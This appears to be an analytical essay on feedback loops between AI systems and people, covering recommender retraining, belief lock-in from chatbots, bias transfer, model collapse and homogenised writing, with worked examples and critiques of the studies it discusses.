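With n apps, viewing settles at 10/(1 − ne) minutes if ne is less than 1. When e is 0.3, one app adds 4.3 minutes to the original 10, so each company could test its app alone and find a modest effect. Two apps together add 15 minutes, because each retrains on viewing that the other has increased. A third would raise the total to 100 minutes, and with a fourth, viewing would never settle.

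Checking accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Once two apps' predictions have settled at 25 minutes, both are exactly right. Their data don't show that the person would have watched for 10 minutes if neither app had made predictions. Each app's local objective is to predict accurately, and extra viewing does not in itself count toward that objective.

Viewing can't grow forever. With two apps and e at 0.6, the formula gives more minutes of viewing by round 18 than there are in a day. People would get bored or fall asleep long before that, so the apps' influence would weaken and viewing would probably settle at some high level. The example shows that adding a system can remove a moderate stable state, but not what would replace it.

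### Results on several learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) proves more general versions of these results. It describes rival map apps that forecast travel times on the same roads. Those times depend on the routes that all the apps recommend. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads such competitors to a single stable outcome.

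*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a condition for convergence that applies directly to the video example. It arranges the systems' influences in a matrix. Each entry limits how far one system's best prediction can move when another system's prediction changes by one unit. The spectral radius of the matrix is the factor by which each round of retraining eventually multiplies a disturbance. If it is below 1, disturbances die out and retraining converges. For two video apps, every entry is e, so the spectral radius is 2e, which is 0.6 in the case that settles and 1.2 in the case that doesn't.

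The number of systems matters less than who influences whom. If ten systems form a ring and each influences only the next one, with a strength of 0.6, the spectral radius is still 0.6 and the systems settle. If each influences all ten that strongly, the spectral radius is 6. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a case with a spectral radius above 1 in which no learning method can avoid losses that keep mounting for a time, but they caution that a value above 1 does not by itself mean that a given set of systems is unstable. They also consider the spectral radius hard to measure in practice. An investigator would have to know how one company's model would have changed if another company had deployed something different, and separate that change from the effects of events that affected both companies.

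One suggested remedy is to penalise each system for moving away from a fixed reference point. In the runaway case, suppose each app's prediction gives two-thirds of the weight to the latest figure and one-third to the original 10 minutes. Both apps then settle on predicting 50 minutes, while the person watches for 70. The system is stable, but only because both companies accept predictions that stay 20 minutes too low. A company judged on its accuracy would have a reason to drop the penalty.

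Slower retraining would not help in the video example, because viewing always exceeds the predictions and even a partial update raises them. It does help when a higher prediction lowers the behaviour it predicts, as a forecast of congestion might. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies this kind of feedback among learners, such as hedge funds, that forecast the same prices. The learners converge if they update cautiously enough. But at any fixed speed of updating, their combined influence on prices can produce chaos if it is large enough, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. Adding learners can therefore make a predictable market unpredictable, even if each learner is as cautious as before.

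Some systems have no stable model. If an outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1. Something similar can happen when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a random mixture of models can be stable where no single model is. In the first example, a mixture that forecasts just above and just below one half equally often is stable, because no single forecast would have had a lower error on the resulting data. The result extends to several learners and covers common training methods, so endless runaway loops may be less of a danger than the simplest models imply. The predictions may still change where people end up.

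### The diversity paradox

In the video example, behaviour is a single number, but real recommenders influence which of many products a person buys. With many products, a feedback loop can affect individuals and the population differently. Recommendations can make each person's purchases more varied while making the population's purchases less varied, a finding known as the diversity paradox.

Each shopper's purchases can become more evenly spread across products while the group's purchases become more concentrated. In an invented example, four shoppers each buy a different favourite drink nine times and vitamins once. After a recommender promotes vitamins to everyone, each buys the favourite five times and vitamins five times, so vitamins grow from 4 of the 40 purchases to 20. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all products sell equally, falls from 0.4 to 0 for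 each shopper and rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for the group.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in simulations based on the purchase histories of 2,191 American Amazon customers. The researchers trained a recommender on six months of real purchases, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. Real records determined when each person shopped and how much they bought. For each purchase, the simulated shopper either picked from the recommender's list of 20 product categories, such as vitamins, or chose independently from a mixture of popular categories, past favourites and unfamiliar ones. The researchers varied the share of purchases that followed recommendations from zero to 100 per cent.

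At full adoption, the average shopper's Gini coefficient was between 11 and 35 per cent lower than with no recommendations, depending on the recommender. The population's coefficient rose with most recommenders. With LightGCN, which concentrated its recommendations on the 20 most popular products, collective diversity fell by 28 per cent and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases more than doubled. But NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, increased individual variety the most, kept collective diversity at full adoption about the same as without recommendations, and made shoppers' purchases overlap less. The paradox therefore depends on the recommender's design, and in this comparison a company could avoid it without giving up accuracy.

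The simulation's result matches that of a field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar, who found that recommendations on a shopping site made individuals' purchases more varied but concentrated total sales. Other field studies, however, including two of Spotify, have linked recommendations to less varied listening by individuals.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a revised version by the same group, added listening data from the music service Last.fm and followed diversity from month to month. At the end of two years, individual variety was again greater at higher adoption, slightly on Amazon and sharply on Last.fm. Collective concentration rose substantially on Amazon and changed little on Last.fm. But when the researchers held adoption fixed, each person's choices became steadily less even over time. The paper therefore calls the apparent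 gain in individual diversity "illusory".

That word overstates the results. Individual diversity declined at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. The simulated shoppers' own habits may be enough to cause the decline, because 80 per cent of the products they consider without a recommender are already popular or past favourites. At the end of the simulation, shoppers who followed recommendations still generally spread their choices more evenly than those who didn't. The revision does establish that the followers' diversity started higher and then declined, rather than continuing to increase.

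The measure can also mislead because both papers calculate a person's Gini coefficient only over products that person has bought at least once. Someone who buys only coffee would score 0, the same as someone who buys fifty products once each. On Last.fm, Barlacchi and colleagues found that one recommender improved people's scores mainly by spreading their listening more evenly over music they already knew. Although both papers compare many recommenders, each simulation contains only one, so neither tests what happens when several learn from the same people.

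Products can come to dominate by luck. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists in lists ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that were popular early rose in the list and attracted still more downloads. Separate groups with the same songs and rules ended up with very different hits, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. Someone who saw only one group might have concluded that its members simply preferred the winning song.

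### Switching a feed on and off

The best field evidence on persistence comes from the social network X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers ran the experiment without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

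Among those who had used the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm made some political attitudes more conservative. For example, 25.2 per cent of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm group also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a less favourable view of Ukraine's president. An index of all these attitudes shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Neither party identification nor affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, changed detectably.

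Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and 11.7 per cent of the people newly assigned to it came to follow conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the newly assigned people had returned to their chronological feeds, they would have seen more conservative posts there than before. People who switched the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, so part of its influence could remain.

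However, no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two halves of the experiment tested different people, who had chosen their original feeds themselves. The difference persisted when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey did not capture, such as a desire for control. The experiment also ended after seven weeks, so it cannot establish whether the new attitudes would have lasted or slowly faded.

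During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues recount that this changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization. The X study also found no effect on attitudes from switching the algorithm off. The Meta study did not test switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it, so it can't show whether the feeds had influenced attitudes earlier. The X result can't settle that question for Facebook, where the content and the algorithm were different.

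Stronger interventions have affected polarization. People who stopped using Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. Another team used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down the feed on X, which changed affective polarization. The 2023 experiment therefore shows only that X's feed had no detectable effect on polarization within seven weeks, not that feeds cannot affect it.

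### From one platform to many

In the X experiment, about 600 people switched the algorithm on while millions of others carried on as before, so random assignment isolates the effect of changing one person's feed while everything else stays the same. Even participants with a chronological feed read posts by people who used the algorithm, and by politicians and activists who may have learned which posts it promotes. Both groups also presumably used other platforms and search engines. Influences that reach everyone cancel out in the comparison, even if those influences are large.

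Adding up the results of separate experiments would not solve this. In the constructed example with e at 0.3, an app adds 4.3 minutes of viewing alone, but 10.7 if another is already running. If two experiments each removed one app from a person who used both, the measured effects would total 21.4 minutes, although the apps together had added only 15. If the experiments instead each added one app for people who used neither, the total would be 8.6. To measure a joint effect, researchers would need to change several systems at once, in different combinations, and preferably for whole communities so that people's influence on one another changed too.

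The X experiment is also weak evidence about intent. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter, as X was then called, introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the platform. The experiment took place after his purchase and about a year before he endorsed Trump, so a reader might still suspect that the conservative tilt it found was deliberate. The algorithmic feed also strongly favoured posts that attracted engagement. Its posts averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. If conservative activists' posts happened to attract more reactions, a system built only to maximise engagement could have produced the tilt. The experiment did not test that explanation, and its results are compatible with either a deliberate or an unintended tilt.

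Lerman argues that harms from recommenders generally arise because the systems optimise clicks and views, which are poor measures of what people value. Lerman calls this mismatch "functional, not intended". The harms could plausibly arise this way without intent, but a position paper about platforms in general can't rule out intent at a particular company. Records of the designs that X rejected would be better evidence.

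The published result alone probably does not mean that X now obliquely intends the shift. Oblique intent requires near certainty that the effect will occur, and the result is only one estimate of a small average effect, from a version of the algorithm that X may since have changed. But X has the data to find out whether its current feed has the same effect.

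## Chatbots that learn from the beliefs they shape

Recommenders learn from what people choose, and chatbots can also learn from what people believe. Developers train a chatbot on people's writing, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. If some of those people got their views from a chatbot, the next version learns partly from views that the last one shaped. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback loop can cause "lock-in", in which a whole population holds a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

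### How honest users and an honest chatbot can lock in an error

Suppose 100 people want to know how long a certain type of battery lasts. Each tests one battery a day, and the results vary around the true figure. They also consult a chatbot, which does no tests itself but learns what everyone currently believes. In the model, confidence is measured by precision, which here is the number of tests a belief seems to rest on.

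Each day, a person averages all their own tests so far and combines the result with the chatbot's latest answer, giving more weight to whichever has more precision. The chatbot combines the 100 people's beliefs in the same way and reports the result the next day. In symbols, the total precision q of participant i grows according to

qᵢ(t + 1) = pᵢ(t + 1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t),

where pᵢ is the precision of i's own evidence and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j. A trust weight of 1 takes j's confidence at face value, 0.1 counts ten of j's tests as one, and 0 ignores j.

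People mistakenly treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its answer already includes what they told it. They count their own tests twice and become too confident. The chatbot learns this inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else, who count it again. Nobody in the model lies, and every participant, including the chatbot, aims only to be accurate.

With N participants, there are N − 1 users and one adviser. Each user gives the adviser a trust weight of λ₂, and the adviser gives each user a weight of λ₁. Each time confidence passes from the users to the adviser and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs settle on the truth if this number is 1 or less. If it exceeds 1, the recirculated confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows only steadily, and beliefs settle on a falsehood. The theorem as printed refers to people's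 private estimates, which approach the truth whatever the weights are, but the proof concerns the combined beliefs.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the number is 0.81. Working through the equations shows that after 100 days, a user is as confident as if they had seen about 480 tests, and their belief keeps approaching the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the number is 1.21, and the user is as confident as if they had seen about 756,000 tests, although the whole group has made only 10,000. The user's own tests account for about 0.01% of their belief.

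The theorem does not give the size of the belief's error, which may be very small. If a single test is typically off by an hour from the true battery life, the locked-in belief in this example is typically off by only 1.3 minutes, because it still averages very many early tests. Someone working alone would need almost six years of daily testing to be as accurate.

Lock-in is more dangerous when the early tests share a fault. The first ten days of tests permanently carry about 61 per cent of the weight. If a faulty charger made every battery seem to last an hour less during those days, the group's belief would stay about 37 minutes too low, however many good tests followed. With weights of 0.09, the error would fall to about seven minutes after 100 days and keep shrinking.

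### Several advisers

Qiu and colleagues work out only the case of one adviser, but their general theorem covers any network. Beliefs lock in when the spectral radius of the matrix of trust weights exceeds 1. A spectral radius also determined whether the video apps' retraining would settle. The table applies the theorem to n users and K advisers, where w is λ₁λ₂, the product of the two trust weights. These calculations are new and do not come from the paper. A result above 1 means that beliefs lock in.

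| Arrangement | Formula | 100 users, two advisers, weights of 0.09 | The same with weights of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fully trusts every adviser, and each adviser learns from everyone | nKw | 1.62 | 2.42 |
| Users split a fixed amount of trust among the advisers | nw | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Each adviser has its own separate users | nw/K | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Separate users, but each adviser learns from everyone | nw | 0.81 | 1.21 |

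In the first arrangement, two companies could each test their own chatbot alone, get 0.81 and conclude that it was safe. Together the chatbots reach 1.62 and lock in an error, which is a joint effect in the strict sense. This happens only if the second chatbot adds to the total trust people place in chatbots. If it instead takes over half of their trust in the first, two chatbots are no worse than one.

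People who consult a second chatbot for confirmation may well add to their trust in chatbots, and they may get less confirmation than they expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Advisers may also learn from one another's output, and in the model, the weight they give one another increases the danger that beliefs lock in. If users split their trust between two advisers and the table gives 0.81, beliefs lock in once each adviser gives the other a weight above 0.19.

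Separate groups of users make lock-in less likely, but the chatbots advising each group may drift apart. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback. One model's audience was 90 per cent Democrats and the other's was 90 per cent Republicans. The two then gave different answers to 12 to 41 per cent of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. Real audiences are probably less divided, although an earlier experiment found that Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude.

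Pooling the feedback largely prevented this drift. In a smaller test, the two models differed on 32 per cent of questions when they learned from separate feedback, but on only 4 per cent when both learned from the whole population. Pooling also reconnects the users, however, which raises the result for weights of 0.11 in the table from 0.61 to 1.21. A remedy for political division could therefore put everyone at risk of the same error.

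*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares one general AI adviser with several specialised ones. In its model, nobody gathers new evidence, and people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others until everyone agrees. The belief they settle on depends on how much weight each person's original evidence gets. For instance, if one group is twice the size of another and people are six times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the larger group's evidence gets 76 per cent of the weight, more than its two-thirds share of the population. A chatbot that learns from people's current beliefs can reinforce that distortion.

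Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the chatbot updates too quickly, essentially no weighting of its training data improves beliefs across the whole range of networks and habits of use they consider. Slower updating makes such a weighting possible. Specialised advisers, each learning about one topic from the group that knows it best, improve beliefs on every topic, and replacing them with one general adviser makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. This result assumes that each adviser is most influential within the group that knows its topic.

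### Simulated believers and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with beliefs expressed in words. They ran 100 agents on a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and gave them views on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model with access to the group's beliefs, and then updated their own. On all four topics, the range of opinion shrank and the group gathered near one extreme.

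The instructions probably contributed to this result, because they described the authority as an expert, required agents to take an unambiguous stance, and did not allow them to call the issue complex. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation did not test whether new evidence could have changed the consensus.

For evidence about people, the researchers used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT models through a free website over a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. Their main measure of diversity covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. It was high when users' concepts came from distant branches of the tree and low when they clustered together.

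Over the year, diversity on this measure fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes. They also examined three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend in diversity turned downwards each time. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

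The timing fits a loop in which each version learns from people influenced by earlier versions, but it also fits other explanations. A new version may write better code or refuse different requests, and so attract different questions. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly on the same date, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage. The analysis also measured which subjects people brought up, not what they believed. Someone who asks only about an election for a month has less varied conversations but may not have changed their mind.

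### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

In the battery example, repetition increases confidence in an error without making the error larger. The error itself can also grow, as Glickman and Sharot found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

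The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets. Because the answers were inconsistent, the program had used their bias to predict them. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time, because the faces did not help it predict the answers and "more sad" was the more common one. When they trained it on correct answers, it showed almost no bias.

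Next, a new group of 50 people judged 300 sets, seeing the program's answer after giving their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before seeing any of the program's answers, and 61 per cent of the time by the last block of the experiment. They gave these later answers before seeing the program's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no detectable change. When the researchers presented the program as a person, or people's answers as a program's, the figure rose to about 55 per cent, so both the answers and the label mattered.

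Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a similar effect. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing such pictures, they chose the white man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

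In these experiments, a program learned a bias from people and passed it on to other people, but nobody retrained the program on the second group's answers, so the experiments did not test a full feedback loop. It is also unknown how long the bias lasts. The same process can also reduce error. When people estimated how many dots were moving to the right, an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased program influenced people just as much as the accurate one, but they reported that it had influenced them less.

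### Model collapse

Model collapse is a related feedback loop that can occur even if nobody's beliefs change. It is the decline in quality that can result when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Models tend to lose rare features of the data first. If 2 per cent of a model's texts contain a certain dialect word and the next model learns from 100 of those texts, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 100 contains the word. A model that learned only from those 100 texts would then never use the word, and neither would its successors.

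Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as developers discarding all earlier data each time they train a new model. But they take the loss of rare material seriously because it may particularly affect marginalised groups.

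Errors level off if developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it, according to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, concluded that mixing real and synthetic data generally leaves some damage unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Both can be right, because a model may do worse than it would with only real data and still not deteriorate indefinitely. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that enough human data prevents collapse, but that more is needed than earlier work implied.

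When many models learn from one another, the outcome depends on which models learn from which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, prove for a broad class of statistical models that errors stay under control if every model receives information, directly or through others, from a reliable source. A model can still collapse when it has a reliable source but other models don't. In one of their examples, a model learns from both a reliable source and a model that trains only on its own output, and both models collapse. A company that curates its own data carefully could therefore still be harmed by another company's carelessness.

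### What could break the loop

People in the lock-in model check facts every day, but above the threshold this makes almost no difference because they give their own results too little weight. Checking helps if it also makes people trust the chatbot less. Someone whose battery dies hours earlier than the chatbot said it would will probably trust it less. But a person with a mistaken view about the causes of a war may never run into anything that shows it is wrong.

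Chatbots also learn from sources other than their users, such as scientific data, old books and computer-checked proofs. The theorem already allows for this, because its adviser can gather its own evidence in every round. The result depends on how much weight the adviser gives to users' opinions, and a model that learns mathematics from computer-checked proofs gives them none. Developers could also remove the double counting by having a chatbot learn only from users' new evidence, such as the day's battery test, and not from their overall beliefs, but people rarely separate the two in ordinary conversation.

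The theorem's practical meaning depends on the trust weights for real chatbots, which nobody has measured. If a billion users each gave a chatbot a weight of 0.5, beliefs would lock in once the chatbot gave each user a weight of over two billionths. But a chatbot might instead divide a fixed total weight among its users, and then their number would make no difference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows.

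There is little direct evidence on whether chatbots have already changed a group's beliefs, and it is inconclusive. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasts moved towards the answers that language models later gave, but most of that movement was towards the truth. After allowing for this, the remaining shift towards the models' forecasts was 0.023 on a scale where 1 would mean adopting them completely, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models tested.

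### The missing baseline

A stronger study would need an estimate of what people would have believed without chatbots. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that this comparison may no longer be possible. Developers can limit model collapse by filtering out synthetic text, keeping old data or paying people to write. These measures can keep the data clean without making the writers independent of AI. An essay written without AI's help may still contain an argument that its author first read in a chatbot's answer.

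Each substitute for the missing baseline has a weakness. Archives from before 2022 contain no views on later events. People who avoid chatbots differ from chatbot users, and they still talk to those users and read what they write. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that words favoured by language models have become more common in academic writing and podcasts, which suggests that the models' influence can spread indirectly. They add that most studies of reliance on AI measure intentions or reported use, not whether people act on its advice without checking it.

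Without a baseline, researchers also cannot tell which of several changes caused a decline. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, present equations in which heavy reliance on AI reduces both people's own thinking and the quality of the data that models learn from. Past a tipping point, the equations lead to a stable state with less capable people and less varied knowledge. Wu, Kang and colleagues offer the equations as a way of thinking about the problem and did not fit them to data.

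Experiments can still measure some of the influence. A company could randomly give some towns a version of its chatbot that learns from users' opinions and others a version that does not, then compare how beliefs change over several years. Such a trial could show how much the chatbot's learning affects beliefs, but not what the towns would have believed if chatbots had never existed.

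## Whether AI assistance makes people's writing and ideas more alike

In experiments on writing, researchers give some people a chatbot and compare their work with that of people without one. Many of these experiments measure collective diversity, which is how much people's choices, texts or ideas differ from one another. Collective diversity can fall even as each person's own work becomes more varied, as in the diversity paradox among shoppers. For example, novelists who use a chatbot may each consider more plots than before, but they may all be considering the same ones.

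### Measuring how alike texts are

The usual method starts with a program that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. Researchers often average it over all the pairs of texts in a group. A higher average means less collective diversity.

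An embedding mixes a text's ideas with its topic, wording and format, so answers to the same question have similar embeddings even if they make different points. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that language models' answers to the same prompt had a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. A similarity score therefore means little without a comparison group that did the same task.

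An average difference between pairs can also hide rare ideas. Suppose that five of ten people compare time to a river and five compare it to a weaver. Of the 45 possible pairs of people, 25 have different ideas. If eight people say river, one says thief and one says fire, only 17 pairs have different ideas, so the group scores lower even though it produced three ideas instead of two. Counting distinct ideas avoids this problem but requires deciding whether, for example, a stream and a river are the same idea.

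Studies of style often give each text a score, such as one for the complexity of its language, and calculate the variance of the scores. This variance doesn't measure differences in content, so it can be high even when every text makes the same argument.

### Doshi and Hauser's story experiment

Doshi and Hauser (2024) report the best-known experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote without AI, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning which writers could use AI.

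Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 per cent and usefulness ratings, which covered matters such as whether a publisher might want the story, by 9.0 per cent. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. But the stories in both AI groups were closer to the average story in their group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea and by 0.7 with up to five. The shift is small, but the similarity scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

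The stories were probably more alike because writers stayed close to the ideas they received, and GPT-4 had generated all the ideas on a topic from the same one-line prompt. Writers could not reword the request or discuss the idea with the model, and they earned nothing extra for a good story, so the experiment tested only one narrow way of using AI. Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors describe later studies of humorous captions and collaborative storytelling in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). In those studies, too, individuals benefited but their collective output became less varied.

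### How large and how general the effect is

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. On average, AI made their output more alike by a small but statistically significant amount, and publication bias did not explain the result. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the difference at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would then resemble its group more than a randomly chosen unassisted work does about 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if AI made no difference.

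The effect was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for a paperclip. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) also reports the effect in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Other studies suggested that it persists when people start a new task without AI. The last two findings are based on few studies, and most of the research concerned text.

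Research on business ideas suggests that people accept less variety because AI's individual ideas can be more appealing. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' and language models' ideas for products under $50 for college students. On average, potential customers were more interested in buying the AI's products, and the AI's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. Persuasive wording did not explain this, since customers' interest hardly changed when AI rewrote the students' ideas. But the AI's ideas were substantially less diverse as a set.

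More recent models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Terwiesch and colleagues raised diversity almost to the human level by pooling ideas from several companies' models, or by asking a model to adopt different personas. Asking for 1,000 ideas instead of 100 also covered much more of the range of possible products. These methods can make one manager's brainstorming session more varied, but the study did not test whether they keep different firms' ideas from being alike. If many managers use the same methods, each may get a varied list that closely resembles the others' lists.

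### Rewriting and speech

Many people use AI to polish what they have already written. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts to see what this does to style. In one part of the research, three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro) rewrote Reddit stories and scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. The variance in writing complexity usually fell, by 21 to 50 per cent where the reduction was significant. The meaning changed little, and 87 per cent of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals. However, variance rose when Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

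The same researchers examined published writing. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity declined among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In the abstracts, it had been falling for years, but it began to fall faster. The amount of AI-written text in a given month helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. This timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but other influences on writers could have changed in the same months.

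Rewriting also made it harder to infer writers' traits from their texts. Programs trained on original texts to guess a writer's age, politics or personality did worse on the rewritten versions, by about six percentage points on average on a standard measure of accuracy. They more often guessed that the writer was older, male or a Democrat. Part of the drop may have occurred because the programs, trained only on unedited writing, missed clues that rewriting had changed but not removed.

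People cannot paste a chatbot's words into speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation, in a study they later extended to April 2026. They compared the use of words that ChatGPT favours with a forecast based on other words that had followed similar trends before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than forecast. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight became less common.

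The rise in "delve" then reversed. Its use fell to 15 per cent below the forecast in science and technology podcasts, and to 35 per cent below in a sample of all subjects. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers began to avoid the word after the media made it well known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less, so people may simply have stopped picking it up. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed at their higher levels of use. Avoiding AI habits can therefore limit convergence, but only when people notice those habits.

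People may notice few of the changes AI makes to their language. In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time, and only 3 per cent of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The researchers had chosen the word at random for each person, so the group did not drift towards either one. A widely used model that said "mug" to everyone would push all its users towards that word.

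### Similar wording and similar thought

These results on wording do not show that people think alike. Two scientists can describe rival theories in equally polished prose, and a person can start saying "delve" without adopting a new opinion. The podcast study also does not establish that vocabulary shrank, because the words ChatGPT avoids did not become less common.

The studies of stories and products come closer to measuring thought because they compare plots and proposals, but they measure only what people submitted. A writer who accepts a chatbot's plot may have had two others in mind and dropped them to save time. To show that people's thinking has converged, researchers would have to take the AI away and test people on something new. The early evidence of carry-over from de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis comes nearest to this. It would also matter how long the effect lasted, because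 a borrowed idea that fades by the next morning is a different problem from a lasting change in how someone thinks.

Ideas can become more alike without getting worse. If a chatbot talks a thousand people out of the same mistake, their answers become more similar and more accurate. Variety is more useful for stories, inventions and scientific guesses, because readers and investors can pick the best of many attempts.

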